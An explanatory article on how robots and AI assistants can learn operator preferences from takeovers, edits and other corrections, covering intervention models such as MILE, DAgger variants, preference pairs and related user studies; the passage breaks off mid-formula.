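# Learning operator preferences from corrections, edits and interventions during deployment

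## What a correction is and what it can tell a learning system

Learning from corrections means improving a robot or an AI assistant by using the corrections its supervisors already make as they work. For example, a driver touches the brake because the cruise control takes a bend too fast, or a programmer tells a coding assistant to put a file back as it was. They are trying to fix an immediate problem, but their corrections are also logged, and engineers can train the next version of the system on them. These data come from real use and take little extra effort to collect. However, people correct a system to get something done, and seldom to explain what they want, so someone has to decide what a correction meant before any algorithm can use it.

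The operator is the person who supervises or uses a deployed agent and can correct it. With an assistant, that is usually the user. A correction is any takeover, stop, edit, rejection or undo by the operator.

### The kinds of correction

An intervention is a correction made while the agent is still acting. It can be a stop, where the operator halts the agent without supplying another action, or a takeover, where the operator temporarily supplies the actions. What the log records depends partly on how the controls work. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) worked with a speed-control function for cars. Pressing the gas pedal overrides the function only until the driver lets go, while pressing the brake switches it off until the driver turns it on again. A long stretch of manual driving after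 braking may therefore mean only that the driver didn't bother to switch the function back on, not that they disliked it for that long.

Other corrections respond to something the agent has already produced, proposed or done. An edit changes an output, a rejection refuses an output or a proposed action, and an undo reverses a completed action. Users of coding agents make many of these corrections in words. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. They used a language model to identify corrections (the user redirects the approach or supplies something missing), rejections (the user refuses or undoes the work) and failure reports (the user says that the result is broken). In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in one of these three ways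 in 45.7%.

That second number depends a good deal on what counts as a correction. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation between a company's senior engineers and a coding assistant and, excluding the opening requests, counted only 20.0% as negative. The difference in users presumably explains part of the gap, but the labelling rules also differed. The Qwen Team told its labelling model to call doubtful cases neutral, whereas Baumann and colleagues count a message that supplies missing information as a correction. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) does not count information that the agent could not have had as pushback, but it does count a question that doubts one of the agent's choices as a correction. None of these rules is wrong, but because they differ, "the user corrected the agent" is already an interpretation by the time it reaches a training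 set.

### A wheelchair and a wall

Take a powered wheelchair that drives itself along a corridor. It comes too close to the wall on its right. Two seconds later the user takes the joystick, steers away and releases it, and the chair drives itself again. Such chairs exist: on the one that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *ChairNav*, the user has control whenever the joystick is off centre. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses an action in a given situation. A much shortened log, with invented numbers, might look like this:

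| Time | In control | Gap to wall | Policy's command | Command carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | policy | 60 cm | straight | straight |
| 3.0 s | policy | 25 cm | slightly right | slightly right |
| 5.0 s | user | 12 cm | straight | hard left |
| 6.5 s | user | 70 cm | slightly right | left |
| 7.0 s | policy | 75 cm | slightly right | slightly right |

This example contains three pieces of information: that the user acted at 5.0 s, what the user did instead of the policy's command, and that the user did nothing at other moments. It helps to keep them separate because each can mislead in a different way. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses separate functions for the probability that a person steps in and the action the person then takes.

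The moment of the takeover suggests that something had gone wrong, but not what. The wall may have been too near, the user may have wanted to turn into a doorway on the left, or the policy may have been fine and the chair failed to follow its own steering command. Schwager and colleagues distinguish voluntary takeovers from mandatory ones, which the system is designed to require when it reaches a situation it cannot handle. A mandatory takeover reveals almost nothing about the user's preferences. Users may also reject work that followed the instructions correctly, so the Qwen Team labels separately whether the user complained and whether the complaint was reasonable.

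What the user did instead is often more informative. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) is based on the observation that people tend to take over a robot arm when it has difficulty entering a narrow step of a task, and to hand it back once it is through. The timing then shows where the hard part is, and the user's actions show a way past it. But actions that get a robot out of trouble are poor evidence of how the user would like it to behave normally. A wheelchair user who swerves hard left because a wall is 12 cm away does not want the chair to swerve hard left in every corridor. Schwager and colleagues describe a real case from a public road. As the car slowed for two successive speed limits, the driver pressed the gas four times, and afterwards explained that they would have liked the car to slow down later and more smoothly. A system that copied the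 four presses would have reproduced a jerky ride that the driver did not want.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed also using the moments when the user did nothing as feedback. *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), the longer account of the same method, states the assumption that while the operator leaves the robot alone, its behaviour is good enough, even where the operator would have acted differently. This is a much weaker claim than saying the operator prefers the behaviour. It still fails for the two critical seconds in the wheelchair log, since at 3.0 s the chair is already too close and the user has not yet moved. Spencer and colleagues allow for this by labelling only the early part of the robot's run as good enough and the last fraction before the takeover as bad, but the engineer has to choose that fraction.

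Operators also stay silent for reasons unrelated to quality. *MILE* (2025) objects that earlier methods handle periods without intervention through constraints or hand-chosen weights, and don't model why the person chose not to step in. The person may approve, or may not be looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that review can become habitual. Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts, and most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure cannot show how many approvals were careless, but it does show that one more approval adds little information. Baumann and colleagues found that programmers who let the agent write practically all the committed code kept 65.0% of the lines it produced, against 55.9% for those who shared the writing, but they cannot tell whether the code was better or the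 scrutiny lower. Satisfied users rarely resolve this ambiguity with praise. The Qwen Team counted 76.6% of replies as neutral and 3.5% as positive.

### Rewards, imitation and preference pairs

To turn such a log into training, engineers draw on three standard methods. One of them starts from a reward, a number that scores what the agent did. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total of rewards over time,

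$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $\gamma$ a number a little below one that makes later rewards count for less. On-policy methods learn only from actions that the current policy has just chosen. Off-policy methods can also use stored data from older versions of the policy or from a person at the controls. The difference matters for corrections, because during a takeover the actions come from the operator.

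Imitation learning doesn't need rewards. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to give high probability to the action a person took in each recorded situation. A cloned policy's small mistakes carry it into situations the demonstrators never visited, where it has no examples to follow and so makes larger mistakes. This problem is usually called covariate shift. For example, if the demonstrators all drove down the middle of a corridor, the data don't show what to do 12 cm from the wall. DAgger, the best-known remedy, lets the learned policy act and asks the expert for the right action in every situation it reaches. Spencer and colleagues point out that the number of expert labels then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, whereas plain cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of that length. They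 also point out that labelling every step is tiresome and can be unsafe when done live. Takeovers are a compromise, since they begin in situations the policy itself has produced but require the operator to supply actions only where they see a need.

A preference pair consists of two outputs or actions for the same situation, one marked as preferred to the other. To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about how preferences arise, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option $y$ in situation $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y^{+}$ to $y^{-}$ at

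$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^{+})}}{e^{r(x,y^{+})} + e^{r(x,y^{-})}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give an even chance, and a large difference gives near certainty.

One could fit the scores and then run reinforcement learning on them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets by without the intermediate step. Suppose the aim is a high score without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model before this round of training, with $\beta$ setting the price of straying. The best policy $\pi^{*}$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on $x$, and this term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Put the result into the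 Bradley-Terry formula, and training the policy $\pi$ means minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. In effect, training raises the probability of the preferred option relative to the other one, measured against where the reference policy stood.

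### Four readings of one takeover

All of these methods can use the wheelchair log. If an engineer treats the log as a demonstration, the rows at 5.0 s and 6.5 s become examples for cloning that show how to steer when the chair is this close to the wall. This assumes that the user's steering is worth copying. If it is, the chair learns to steer away from the wall once it is close, but those two rows don't train it to avoid getting that close.

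The row at 5.0 s also contains a preference pair, because the policy's command was "straight" and the user chose "hard left". Using this pair assumes only that hard left was better than straight, not that it was the best choice. The log has no second command at 3.0 s, where the mistake began. An engineer who wants a pair there has to construct one, which requires guessing how long the user waited before intervening.

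A learning system can also ignore the steering and attach a negative reward to the policy's commands shortly before the takeover at 5.0 s. The user's skill with the joystick then doesn't matter, but their reason for taking over matters a great deal, and the penalty doesn't indicate which way to steer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both this method and learning from the corrected trajectory, which makes no direct use of the fact that a correction occurred. The two methods can therefore learn from the same takeover while using almost entirely different evidence from it.

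The most ambitious interpretation treats the log as evidence about the user's objective. Suppose the user trades speed against distance from walls, with weights the chair has to estimate. A takeover at 12 cm makes sense if distance matters a lot to the user, so the chair raises its estimate of that weight and keeps further from walls, even in corridors where nobody has ever corrected it. The more widely the chair applies what it infers, the more harm a wrong inference can do. If the user steered left to greet a neighbour, and the engineer didn't include that as a possible motive, the chair will infer a dislike of walls and apply it everywhere. But learning nothing is also a problem. An article on Robohub explains that most robots treat a push from a person as a disturbance and return to their original course once the person lets go, as the chair does in the last line of the log, where it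 is again steering slightly right.

### How operators differ from paid annotators

Much of the theory of preference learning developed around annotators whom companies pay to compare two answers from a language model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) argues for learning from operators' edits. It reasons that people who edit a draft need the result themselves, so their edits can be expected to be of reasonable quality, whereas annotators' labels typically need a quality check. A log of these edits also provides text to imitate, a preference pair and a penalty that depends on how much the user changed.

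A user who corrects a system has a real stake in the email or trip at hand, but not in training the next model. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) distinguishes explicit feedback, which people give through an interface built for it, from implicit feedback, which a system infers from what people do for their own purposes, perhaps without knowing that anyone will use it. People who are busy with a task limit the effort they put into feedback. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), users of chat assistants responded to the latest turn and adjusted the output just enough to get on with the task. When users leave a sentence unchanged in such an edit, they may have liked it or merely found it acceptable.

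An annotator also sees two answers side by side, usually both from the model, whereas an operator sees only what the agent did and has a second option only by producing it. Misra and colleagues stress that this difference changes both the mathematics and the results in practice. They recover the Bradley-Terry model for edits only by assuming that the chance of a user turning version A into version B, divided by the chance of the reverse edit, equals the ratio of B's probability to A's under the ideal policy. Taken literally, this means that when two versions are nearly equally good, users would be almost as likely to change the better one into the worse one as the reverse. That is hard to believe of someone trying to finish an email, though the assumption may work as an approximation when the difference in quality is large.

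The wheelchair user is in the same position. They know that 12 cm from the wall was too close, but the chair never gave them a choice between passing at 30 cm and taking a longer route to pass at 60 cm.

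## When people step in

The wheelchair user took the joystick when the gap to the wall was 12 cm. If this user reacts as soon as the chair comes closer than they like, their limit is probably not far above 12 cm. If they were looking at their phone, or expected the chair to straighten itself out, the limit could be 30 cm. The log is the same in both cases, so a learning method needs an intervention model, an assumption about how likely the operator is to intervene in a given situation.

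Researchers also need intervention models for simulation. Trials with people are slow, so much of the development of these algorithms relies on simulated operators, which need a rule for when to step in. If that rule doesn't match when people step in, the algorithm that performs best in simulation may not perform best with real operators.

### A gap in value

The value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward one can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carrying on in some specified way. The simplest intervention model compares two such values, the operator's action and the robot's. In the version from Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, the robot would take action $\pi(s)$, the operator would take $\pi_{\text{op}}(s)$, and

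$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{op}}(s)) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ around 0.95. The threshold $\delta$ sets how much worse the robot's action has to be before the operator objects. The reference values $Q_{\text{ref}}$ need not match the operator's own skill, which is a sensible choice: a passenger can tell that the driver is braking too late without being able to drive.

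Taken literally, though, this model describes an unusual operator, who responds to a bad action in the same step 19 times out of 20 and intervenes for no reason in one step out of 20. With a robot that acts ten times a second, the operator would have almost no time to react and would take over for no reason about every two seconds. They would also have to know the robot's action before the robot takes it. Luo and colleagues warn that the model may not represent people well, and they also tested their algorithm with a person supervising a real robot arm.

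### Effort and expectation

In *MILE*, the operator can't see the robot's next action and has to predict it. Someone who sees a robot arm swinging towards a glass jar grabs the controls because they expect a collision. If the jar is plastic they may let it go, since less is at stake. Suppose the operator would take action $a$ themselves, and let $\hat\pi$ be their mental model of the robot, meaning what they believe it will do. MILE's probability of an intervention is then

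$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s,a)=\Phi\Big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big]-c\Big).$$

The first two terms give the gap between the value of the operator's own action and the value they expect from the robot. The number $c$ is the effort of intervening. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, turns the result into a probability: 0.5 at zero, close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. Statisticians call this a probit model. Some values:

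| Gap the operator expects | Easy to intervene, $c=0.5$ | Hard to intervene, $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

In the middle row, a user whose hand rests on the joystick corrects the same error about 69 times in a hundred, while a user who has to reach for the joystick corrects it about 16 times. An engineer who only counted corrections would wrongly conclude that the first user had the worse chair. Errors of different sizes can also produce the same correction rate, since a gap of 2.5 with $c=2$ also gives 0.69. The rate depends only on the difference between the gap and the effort, so one of them must be known to work out the other. In the top row, the user wrongly expects the chair to turn away from the wall. They see no gap, so when intervening takes effort they hardly ever step in, however bad the chair's actual next move is.

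In practice, the researchers set MILE's $c$ and the width of the normal curve separately for each task, because the numbers in the formula differ in scale from task to task. They did not measure anybody's effort to get $c$. It was 3 for a lunar-landing game and 150 for a simulated arm pressing a button, and in simulation they tuned it so that interventions stayed below 30%. On their real robot arm, they used a $c$ of 70 and a width of 100, which gives an intervention probability of about 0.24 even when the gap is zero.

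### How a step without intervention teaches

The formula contains values that nobody has measured. MILE removes them by assuming that the operator is a noisy expert who picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Writing $\pi_h$ for the operator's policy, the common denominator cancels and

$$\ln \pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln \pi_h(a'\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

Every difference in value becomes a difference in log-probability, so the intervention model needs only the operator's policy and the operator's mental model of the robot. MILE uses one neural network for each. The robot will later run the network for the operator's policy, because the aim is for the robot to act as the operator would.

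Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors, with equal weights in the experiments. The first measures how badly the two networks together predicted, at every step in the log, whether the operator would intervene. The second is the ordinary behavioural cloning error on the operator's actions, calculated only for takeovers.

Suppose the chair is rolling down the middle of a corridor and the networks give a 60% chance that the user will intervene, but the user does nothing. Training then lowers that 60%. It can do so by raising the probability that the policy assigns to whatever the user expected the chair to do, which moves the policy towards behaviour that the user let pass. It can also change the mental model until the user seems to have expected something better. The log doesn't show which change is right. On the real robot, the researchers start the mental model from the same three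 runs that they show to the operator, so it is at least based on something the operator has seen. They discard the mental model after training.

In simulation, the researchers compared MILE with five other methods on the lunar-landing game and three robot-arm tasks, giving each method the same number of interventions. MILE was best or tied for best on all four. On two of the arm tasks, they also trained it in repeated rounds of one episode each. Within ten rounds it matched the expert who supplied the interventions, and it then did better than the expert. But the simulated operators used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, so only MILE's assumptions fitted the data exactly. The other methods also normally start with some demonstrations, and the imitation methods among them became competitive once the researchers provided these.

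The test on the real arm is more convincing because a person decided when to intervene. The arm had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. Its initial policy, cloned from 120 demonstrations, couldn't do it. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, MILE reached 80% success, while the imitation methods barely improved.

A separate study with ten participants tested the intervention model itself on this task. People could take over whenever they liked and did so 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a rule that always says "no intervention", and better than a neural network trained to classify interventions from the earlier rounds. So the formula captures something about timing, though the study doesn't separate the effect of effort from that of expectation. Participants had also just watched three runs of the initial policy, which favours a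 model that assumes they know what the robot will do. *MILE* lists that assumption as a limitation. It also lists the model's use of only the current state, which means the model can't represent an operator who waits to see whether the robot recovers.

### Errors that add up

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, build their model around this kind of waiting. Their operator keeps a running total of how bad the last $w$ steps have been and intervenes when it passes a threshold:

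$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} e(s_i,a_i) > \alpha .$$

Here $e$ is the error the operator perceives in each step. Suppose the chair drifts towards the wall with an error of 0.2 per step and $w$ is 30. A user with $\alpha = 1$ takes over at the sixth step, and a user with $\alpha = 5$ at the twenty-sixth. If the error is 0.1 per step, the total never gets much above 3, so the second user never intervenes. A single large error can still make even a distracted operator intervene at once.

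The researchers had people supervise simulated cars to collect data, but they don't report how many took part. Operators delayed without any prompting. Sometimes they didn't react in time, sometimes they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes they took control too late to avoid a crash. How often they delayed is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers also gave them a target threshold and raised it as the policy improved.

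Operators then rated each intervention from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (the car has crashed, or the operator cannot prevent it). The method uses this rating as the threshold $\alpha$ and derives preference pairs from it. If a stretch of driving led to an intervention at level 3, its total error must have been above that level. A stretch that passed without intervention under a threshold of 3 or lower must have stayed below it, so the first stretch is worse. The Bradley-Terry model uses many such comparisons to estimate the error in each step. The policy then learns to avoid steps with a high estimated error, including those long before the takeover. The rating is the weak point because it describes how bad things had become rather than how late the operator was, so an operator who reacts instantly when another car cuts in might also have to answer "3".

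On a simulated four-lane highway, the resulting policy crashed or left its side of the road in 34% of runs. The rate was 85% for HG-DAgger, which imitates what operators do when they take over, and 100% for the method of Spencer and colleagues, which also drove the fastest. That method was set to treat everything earlier than 30 steps before a takeover as good driving, so when operators took over late, it learned from a lot of bad driving labeled as good.

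Some of the improvement came from runs that nobody supervised, which Zhu and colleagues added and in which every crash automatically counted as a 4. Without these runs, the crash rate rose to 50%. It rose to 58% when they replaced the operators' ratings with the target thresholds, so the ratings also helped. At a simulated intersection, their method completed about as many left turns as HG-DAgger (51% against 52%) but crashed somewhat less often.

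Their best-controlled test of delay used a simulated operator and a simulated humanoid robot. They trained HG-DAgger on three equal-sized sets of interventions, changing only how late the operator intervened. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones, a total drop of about a fifth.

### What eight supervisors did

Teegavarapu and colleagues collected data on people before building their intervention model. In their pilot, eight participants who already knew how to operate a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. This produced 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them during interventions. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used these policies to estimate the best achievable value $V^*(s)$ in every situation and the value $Q^*(s,a)$ of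 every action.

Before a takeover, $V^*$ had typically levelled off or fallen for several steps, and this pattern held for every participant and every task. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions just before takeovers had nearly the same value as its actions at other times. This counts against the idea that people react to single bad actions, and so against the value-gap model and any other model that considers only the present moment. However, the participants had been introduced to the intervention protocol, and the researchers describe them as intervening when they judged the behaviour unsuccessful or progress insufficient. If the introduction used those words, some of the result may reflect the instructions.

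The corrections themselves were poor. After a participant's action, the shortest remaining path to the goal was on average 3.16 times as long as after the best action. In demonstrations, where a person performs the whole task, it was 1.91 times as long. About 30% of intervention segments left the robot further from success than when they began. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

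Participants also often steered towards a different solution from the one the policy finally reached. In the same situations, the finished policy favoured other actions, which had $Q^*$ values at least as high. Since people and policy both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, the researchers conclude that they had mostly found different ways to do the task, such as grasping an object from the left or right.

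All these scores call for caution because $Q^*$ measures how well an action works if the reference policy takes over afterwards. A person who approaches from the left and plans to finish there may get a low score because the reference policy would go back and approach from the right. The comparison with demonstrations is safer because both were scored with the same measure.

### A model of stalled progress

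The intervention model that came out of this pilot looks at progress over the last $k$ steps:

$$P(\text{intervene})=\begin{cases}p_1 & \text{if } V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<\delta\\ p_2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The researchers chose the window and threshold that best predicted the participants' interventions and got $k=9$ and $\delta=-0.158$, with intervention probabilities of about 0.60 below the threshold and 0.38 above it. The negative threshold is odd for a model of stalled progress, because a robot that stands still has a difference of zero and so gets the lower probability. Since $V^*$ runs roughly from 0 to 1, the higher probability applies only after a sizeable setback within nine steps, such as dropping the object. The two probabilities are also fairly close.

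On data held back from the fitting, the model caught 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predicted interventions were right. A rule based on the quality of the current action caught 45%, and 11% of its predictions were right. Random guessing at the rate people intervened was right 8% of the time. Recent progress thus predicts takeovers better than the current action does, but neither comes close to predicting when a particular person will step in.

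A rough model of when people intervene might still be good enough for choosing between algorithms. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks and ranked the algorithms by final success. They then repeated the ranking with simulated operators. The progress model produced the same ranking as the human operators (a rank correlation of 1.0), while the other intervention models changed the order of the established methods.

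Six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But swapping two adjacent algorithms would have lowered the correlation to 0.94, and with four people and two tasks such a swap could easily happen by chance. Three of the six were also close variants of one another, including the researchers' own Q-OIL, which rewards the robot for following corrections. The ranking also doesn't measure how large the differences are. The result supports using the progress model to screen algorithms before a human trial, but it is weak evidence that people decide in the way the model describes.

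### Other people, other cues

In larger studies, a robot's recent behaviour also affected when people stepped in, but progress wasn't always the deciding factor. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and to help it once per mission (*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*). Participants said they stepped in when the robot stopped, got stuck near a wall or went back over old ground. People who supervised a physical robot in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) named much the same cues.

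All of Jiang and colleagues' participants saw the same recorded run until they intervened, so differences in timing came from the people. Novices stepped in clearly earlier than the rest. Experienced operators, of whom there were only five, gave the robot time to free itself, and one said after a mission that they should have waited even longer. In MILE's terms, the two groups have different mental models of the same robot. After early help from novices, the robot covered no significantly larger area than when left alone. An early takeover can therefore mean that the operator has high standards or doesn't know what the robot can recover from.

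The largest set of data comes from *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), which used 3,585 corrections by 120 people who could grab a robot arm while it carried blocks to coloured holes. A neural network given seven features of the arm's motion predicted the corrections better than one given only the efficiency of the path. The researchers conclude that people judge the history of a movement, but both networks had access to the history, so the comparison shows only that people respond to more than efficiency. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved predictions of all but the latest corrections. This is some evidence against a model in which people judge only progress, although distance at one moment is not the same as progress over several.

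People often waited until the end of the task to make these corrections. Early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, so the researchers didn't analyse them separately. When the arm was heading for a hole of the wrong colour or aiming slightly off target, people may not have been able to tell until it was nearly there.

In their earlier user study, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), Wang and colleagues report that people tended to intervene sooner when the robot appeared more competent, sometimes without need. Zhu and colleagues build the opposite pattern into their data collection, raising the threshold so that operators step in later as the robot improves. If Wang and colleagues' finding holds more widely, the policy hasn't necessarily become worse when operators step in sooner late in training.

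Operators also differ in more than timing. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes each user of a web-browsing agent by how often they intervene, how much of the work they do themselves, when in the task they act and whether they give control back. Two users who intervene equally often can differ on the other three, and none of the four models above would distinguish them.

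Sometimes operators step in when their instructions tell them to. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives operators a written procedure. In the first three to five episodes, they complete the task themselves. After that, if the robot goes badly astray, they leave it to explore until the episode runs out of time. They step in again only after five failures in a row, and then for a whole episode. The researchers admit that nobody can follow this strictly, but to the extent that operators do, the long stretches without intervention contain some of the robot's worst behaviour. A method like MILE would treat those stretches as evidence that the robot was behaving well.

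## Learning from what the operator did instead

An engineer can either train the policy to copy what the operator did during a takeover or use it as the preferred half of a preference pair.

### From labels to takeovers

The copying methods descend from DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which an expert labels the situations that the learned policy gets into. After each round, the new labels join all the earlier data, and the policy retrains on the whole collection before acting in the next round. Each new policy makes slightly different mistakes, so each round adds labels for situations that nobody thought to demonstrate. The theory assumes a no-regret training procedure, which means that over many rounds the policies fit the growing collection about as well, on average, as the best single policy could have. Some policy in the series then does well in the situations it creates for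 itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that this guarantee depends on how good a fit is achievable in the situations the policy visits. The survey also notes that the guarantee does not cover a limited amount of data, and a person making a journey will supply only a limited amount.

Labelling is awkward when the expert is a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected in *HG-DAgger* that DAgger collects action labels from people while they are not fully in control. Suppose the wheelchair user pushes the joystick slightly left, but the chair keeps following the policy. This feels like a sluggish motor, so the user pushes harder, and the log records a hard left when a gentle one was correct.

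In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the person decides to take over. The person has full control, so they can see the effect of each movement and adjust, and they hand control back once they are satisfied. The method adds their actions during the takeover to the dataset and retrains the policy on it. Kelly and colleagues report better driving than with DAgger or plain cloning, both in simulation and on a real vehicle. The method also learns a threshold for the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the finished policy will perform badly.

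Some later versions let the robot ask for help. In ThriftyDAgger, for example, the robot asks when a situation looks unfamiliar or the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of these requests as a key influence on the quality of the corrections and on how much the policy improves.

A more practical problem is that takeovers are short. If an operator supplied 50 of 1,000 recorded steps, cloning on the whole log would devote most of its effort to imitating the robot's own behaviour. The usual remedy gives each step a weight $w_i$ and minimises

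$$-\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

If the operator's steps make up 5% of the data, giving them a weight of 19 and the others a weight of 1 makes both groups count equally. Intervention Weighted Regression, from the 2020 work on remote teleoperation, and the later system Sirius both use weights in this way to give takeover data more influence. But a weight only changes how much an example counts, so giving an overridden command a weight of zero makes the policy ignore it without teaching the policy to avoid it.

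### Learning to recover

The larger problem with copying takeovers is that they come late. A policy that clones the user's hard left in the wheelchair log learns to swerve away from the wall but not to avoid getting close to it. Giving the takeover more weight only makes the policy swerve harder.

A policy can also repeat the swerve where it serves no purpose. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the tunnel experiment) trained HG-DAgger policies for a robot arm. Some policies learned from operators who watched the arm and stepped in when an error occurred or looked likely. Others learned from operators who could preview the arm's planned motion and step in earlier. The researchers counted unnecessary recoveries, such as the arm backing off from an object it was about to grasp correctly. In 120 successful runs with each kind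 of policy, they found 214 unnecessary recoveries by the policies trained on late corrections and 21 by those trained on early ones.

Both training sets contained similar shares of corrections, so that share doesn't explain the difference. The late-trained policies also made fewer unnecessary recoveries when the training data included more ordinary demonstrations: 92 with the fewest demonstrations, 74 with an intermediate number and 48 with the most, each over 40 runs. This is consistent with the policies copying recoveries roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the training data. However, someone has to judge which recoveries were unnecessary, and the count leaves out failed runs, in which a recovery might have helped.

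### Marking the steps before a takeover

A preference pair can push the policy away from a bad command as well as towards a good one. But there is usually no second command for the moment when the mistake began, as in the wheelchair log.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, do without the pair. They label the $K$ steps before each takeover undesirable, with $K=10$, and treat every other step as desirable, whether the operator or the robot chose the action. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot commands. For a recorded action $a$ in situation $s$, let

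$$r=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this round of training. This is zero if the action is as likely as before and positive if it has become more likely. Training then maximises the average of

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z_0) & \text{for a desirable action}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r) & \text{for an undesirable one.}\end{cases}$$

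The number $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the actions the new policy would choose, so it measures how far the policy has moved overall. A desirable action scores well if its probability has risen by more than this average, and an undesirable action scores well if its probability hasn't. Because the method compares each action with an average, it doesn't need a second action for the same situation.

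The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ account for the physical distance between movements, which ordinary training ignores because these models produce movements as tokens, like words. If the right token means "turn 10 degrees", ordinary training treats "11 degrees" and "90 degrees" as equally wrong. So Xia and colleagues give a desirable action more weight when the model's current prediction is physically far from it, and an undesirable action more weight when the prediction is still close to it.

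On four simulated tasks, 50 supervised runs per task raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. The same loss without the distance-based weights reached 43.5%. DAgger and Sirius finished at 39.0% and 39.5%, slightly below the starting rate. DPO did worst, at 37.0%, but the researchers had created its rejected actions by adding random noise to the model's predictions, so it had no real mistakes to learn from. On a real arm that had to fit a square onto a peg, DAgger stayed at 13 successful runs out of 20, while the weighted loss raised the count from 13 to 17, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

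The researchers also tested for forgetting by training on altered versions of three tasks, with objects moved or recoloured, and measuring success on the original versions. Success fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with DAgger and to 28% with Sirius, but reached 45.3% with their method. Their method includes a reference policy that discourages large changes, though DPO has one too and its success still fell to 33.3%.

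The weak point is $K$. At 20 actions per second, the rate used to record demonstrations on the real arm, ten steps cover half a second. The wheelchair was already too close to the wall two seconds before its user reacted, so a half-second window would leave most of those two seconds labeled as desirable driving. A longer window would include the mistake, but it would also label good driving as undesirable whenever the operator had reacted quickly.

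### Projecting a correction forward

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, keep the pair and apply it to situations that the agent never reached. Their simulated car shows the driver where it will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it repeats its current action $a_n$. If this path ends in a crash, the driver takes over and chooses a different action $a_h$. The method then assumes that the driver would also prefer $a_h$ to $a_n$ at each of the first $L$ points on the predicted path, $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_L$. One takeover thus produces a whole series of pairs, each of which adds the loss

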